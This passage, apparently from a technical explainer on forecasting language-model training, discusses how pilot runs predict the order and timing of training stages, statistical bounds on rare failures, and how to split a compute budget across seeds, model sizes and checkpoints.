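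### Order and timing of stages

Smaller runs are more useful for predicting the order of early stages than their timing. That order has held across seeds and model sizes, so a developer can reasonably expect it in a larger transformer trained on similar text.

Timing depends on details that often change between a pilot and the large run, such as batch size, which developers often increase for larger models. Aoyama and colleagues' rule for when induction heads form adjusts for batch size, but its estimate for the Pythia models was too early by a factor of about 2.5.

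Even a forecast this imprecise can help a developer decide when to save checkpoints. If the developer expects induction heads to form after about 1.5 billion tokens, saving checkpoints frequently from 0.5 to 5 billion tokens allows for a threefold error in either direction. That range is less than 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token run.

Forecasts of later skills are weaker because the order Liu and colleagues found depends on how they define learning a skill, and their method cannot predict what happens later in a run.

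### Structures and rare failures

Suppose that each run has the same chance p of some failure, and that n independent pilots all succeed. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Pilots without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
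| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten pilots without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about one in four. This limit is one-sided, so it is somewhat lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval. The same calculation applies to internal structure, so if all ten pilots form a certain kind of attention head, up to 26% of runs might still lack it.

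These limits apply to the large run only if it has the same failure rate as the pilots. For example, the 40 PolyPythias runs below 410 million parameters included no outliers, which gives an upper limit of 7% on the outlier rate. The two outliers at 410 million could be chance, but a developer who had used the smaller runs as pilots would have had no warning. Pilots can also overestimate the risk. In *K2-Horizon*, the larger model of each pair had fewer loss spikes.

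More pilots can give a more precise estimate of how often a structure forms, but they don't make the outcome of a single run more certain. If the structure forms in half of all runs, a hundred pilots will establish that rate fairly well, but the large run will still have a 50% chance of forming it. Developers can then only check which outcome they got. Signs in the weights might help, but van der Wal and colleagues' hidden-state method separated bad runs from good ones only near the end of training.

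Developers can often undo a loss spike by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, though this takes extra time and computation. A missing ability or an unwanted internal mechanism is harder to deal with because it may not show up in the loss curve.

### More seeds, sizes or checkpoints

By Lourie and colleagues' estimate, a run with 1 billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million. Developers can divide such a budget in different ways:

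| Use of the budget | Example | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| More seeds | 64 runs at 134M | Spread, separate clusters and failure rate at one size | How these change with size |
| More sizes | 2 runs at 540M, 4 at 268M, 8 at 134M, 16 at 67M and 32 at 34M | The trend with size | Outcomes too rare for a few runs per size |
| More checkpoints of the large run | Extra storage and testing, with almost no extra training | Timing and short-term noise in the run that matters | What another seed would have done |

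If all 64 runs at one size succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate at that size would be 4.6%. Training the range of sizes in the second row takes about the same amount of compute, but the runs at the two largest sizes could easily all succeed even if the true failure rate there were 25%.

For a loss forecast, repeating small runs can be a cheap way to reduce random error. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to the logarithm of the reducible loss (the loss minus ε) at two sizes, the larger with 100 times the compute of the smaller. The target has 10,000 times the compute of the larger pilot. If y₁ and y₂ are the two logarithms, the forecast is

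y = 3y₂ − 2y₁

If each pilot has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the forecast's error has a standard deviation of √(9 + 4) · σ, or 3.6σ. Five seeds at each size would reduce this to 1.6σ. Replacing the larger pilot with one that uses 100 times as much compute would have the same effect, but would take much more compute than the extra seeds. However, only the larger pilot would help show whether the straight line is wrong, because extra seeds reduce only the random error.

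Tuning draws on the same compute budget as repeated seeds. Trying 256 combinations of settings at 34 million parameters takes a quarter of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run. Tuning may still be worthwhile, since repeating a run with new seeds cannot correct a bad learning rate that all the runs share.

Extra checkpoints are usually worth saving because they are the only data from the large run itself. They also reduce the risk of being misled by a chance result at a single checkpoint. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated an effect on BLiMP from the last checkpoint and from the average over the second half of training, and the two estimates had opposite signs in 6 of 12 combinations of model size and training text. For the average of ten benchmarks, the two estimates always had the same sign.

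### Arguments for and against predictability

The argument that development is predictable rests on regularities seen in many experiments. Loss changes smoothly with compute, different seeds reach nearly the same loss, and early stages usually come in the same order. Larger models also seem less sensitive to their settings, so a large run should be less erratic than the smaller pilot runs. Developers have to choose data and settings somehow, and pilot runs clearly lead to better choices than guessing.

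The argument against relying on pilots is that these regularities mostly concern averages over many tokens or questions. A developer may care more about a single dangerous ability, internal mechanism or failure, and pilots are least informative about those. A frontier run also tends to differ from its pilots in more than size, for instance in its batches, data or hardware. The statistical limits above do not cover such differences, however many pilots there are.

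The two sides could test their views by recording forecasts before large runs begin, with a probability for each outcome. One successful run is weak evidence about whether a predicted failure rate of 5% was right. But if developers predicted this rate for 20 independent runs and four or more failed, the forecasts would be in serious doubt, because this would happen less than 2% of the time if the rate were really 5%.
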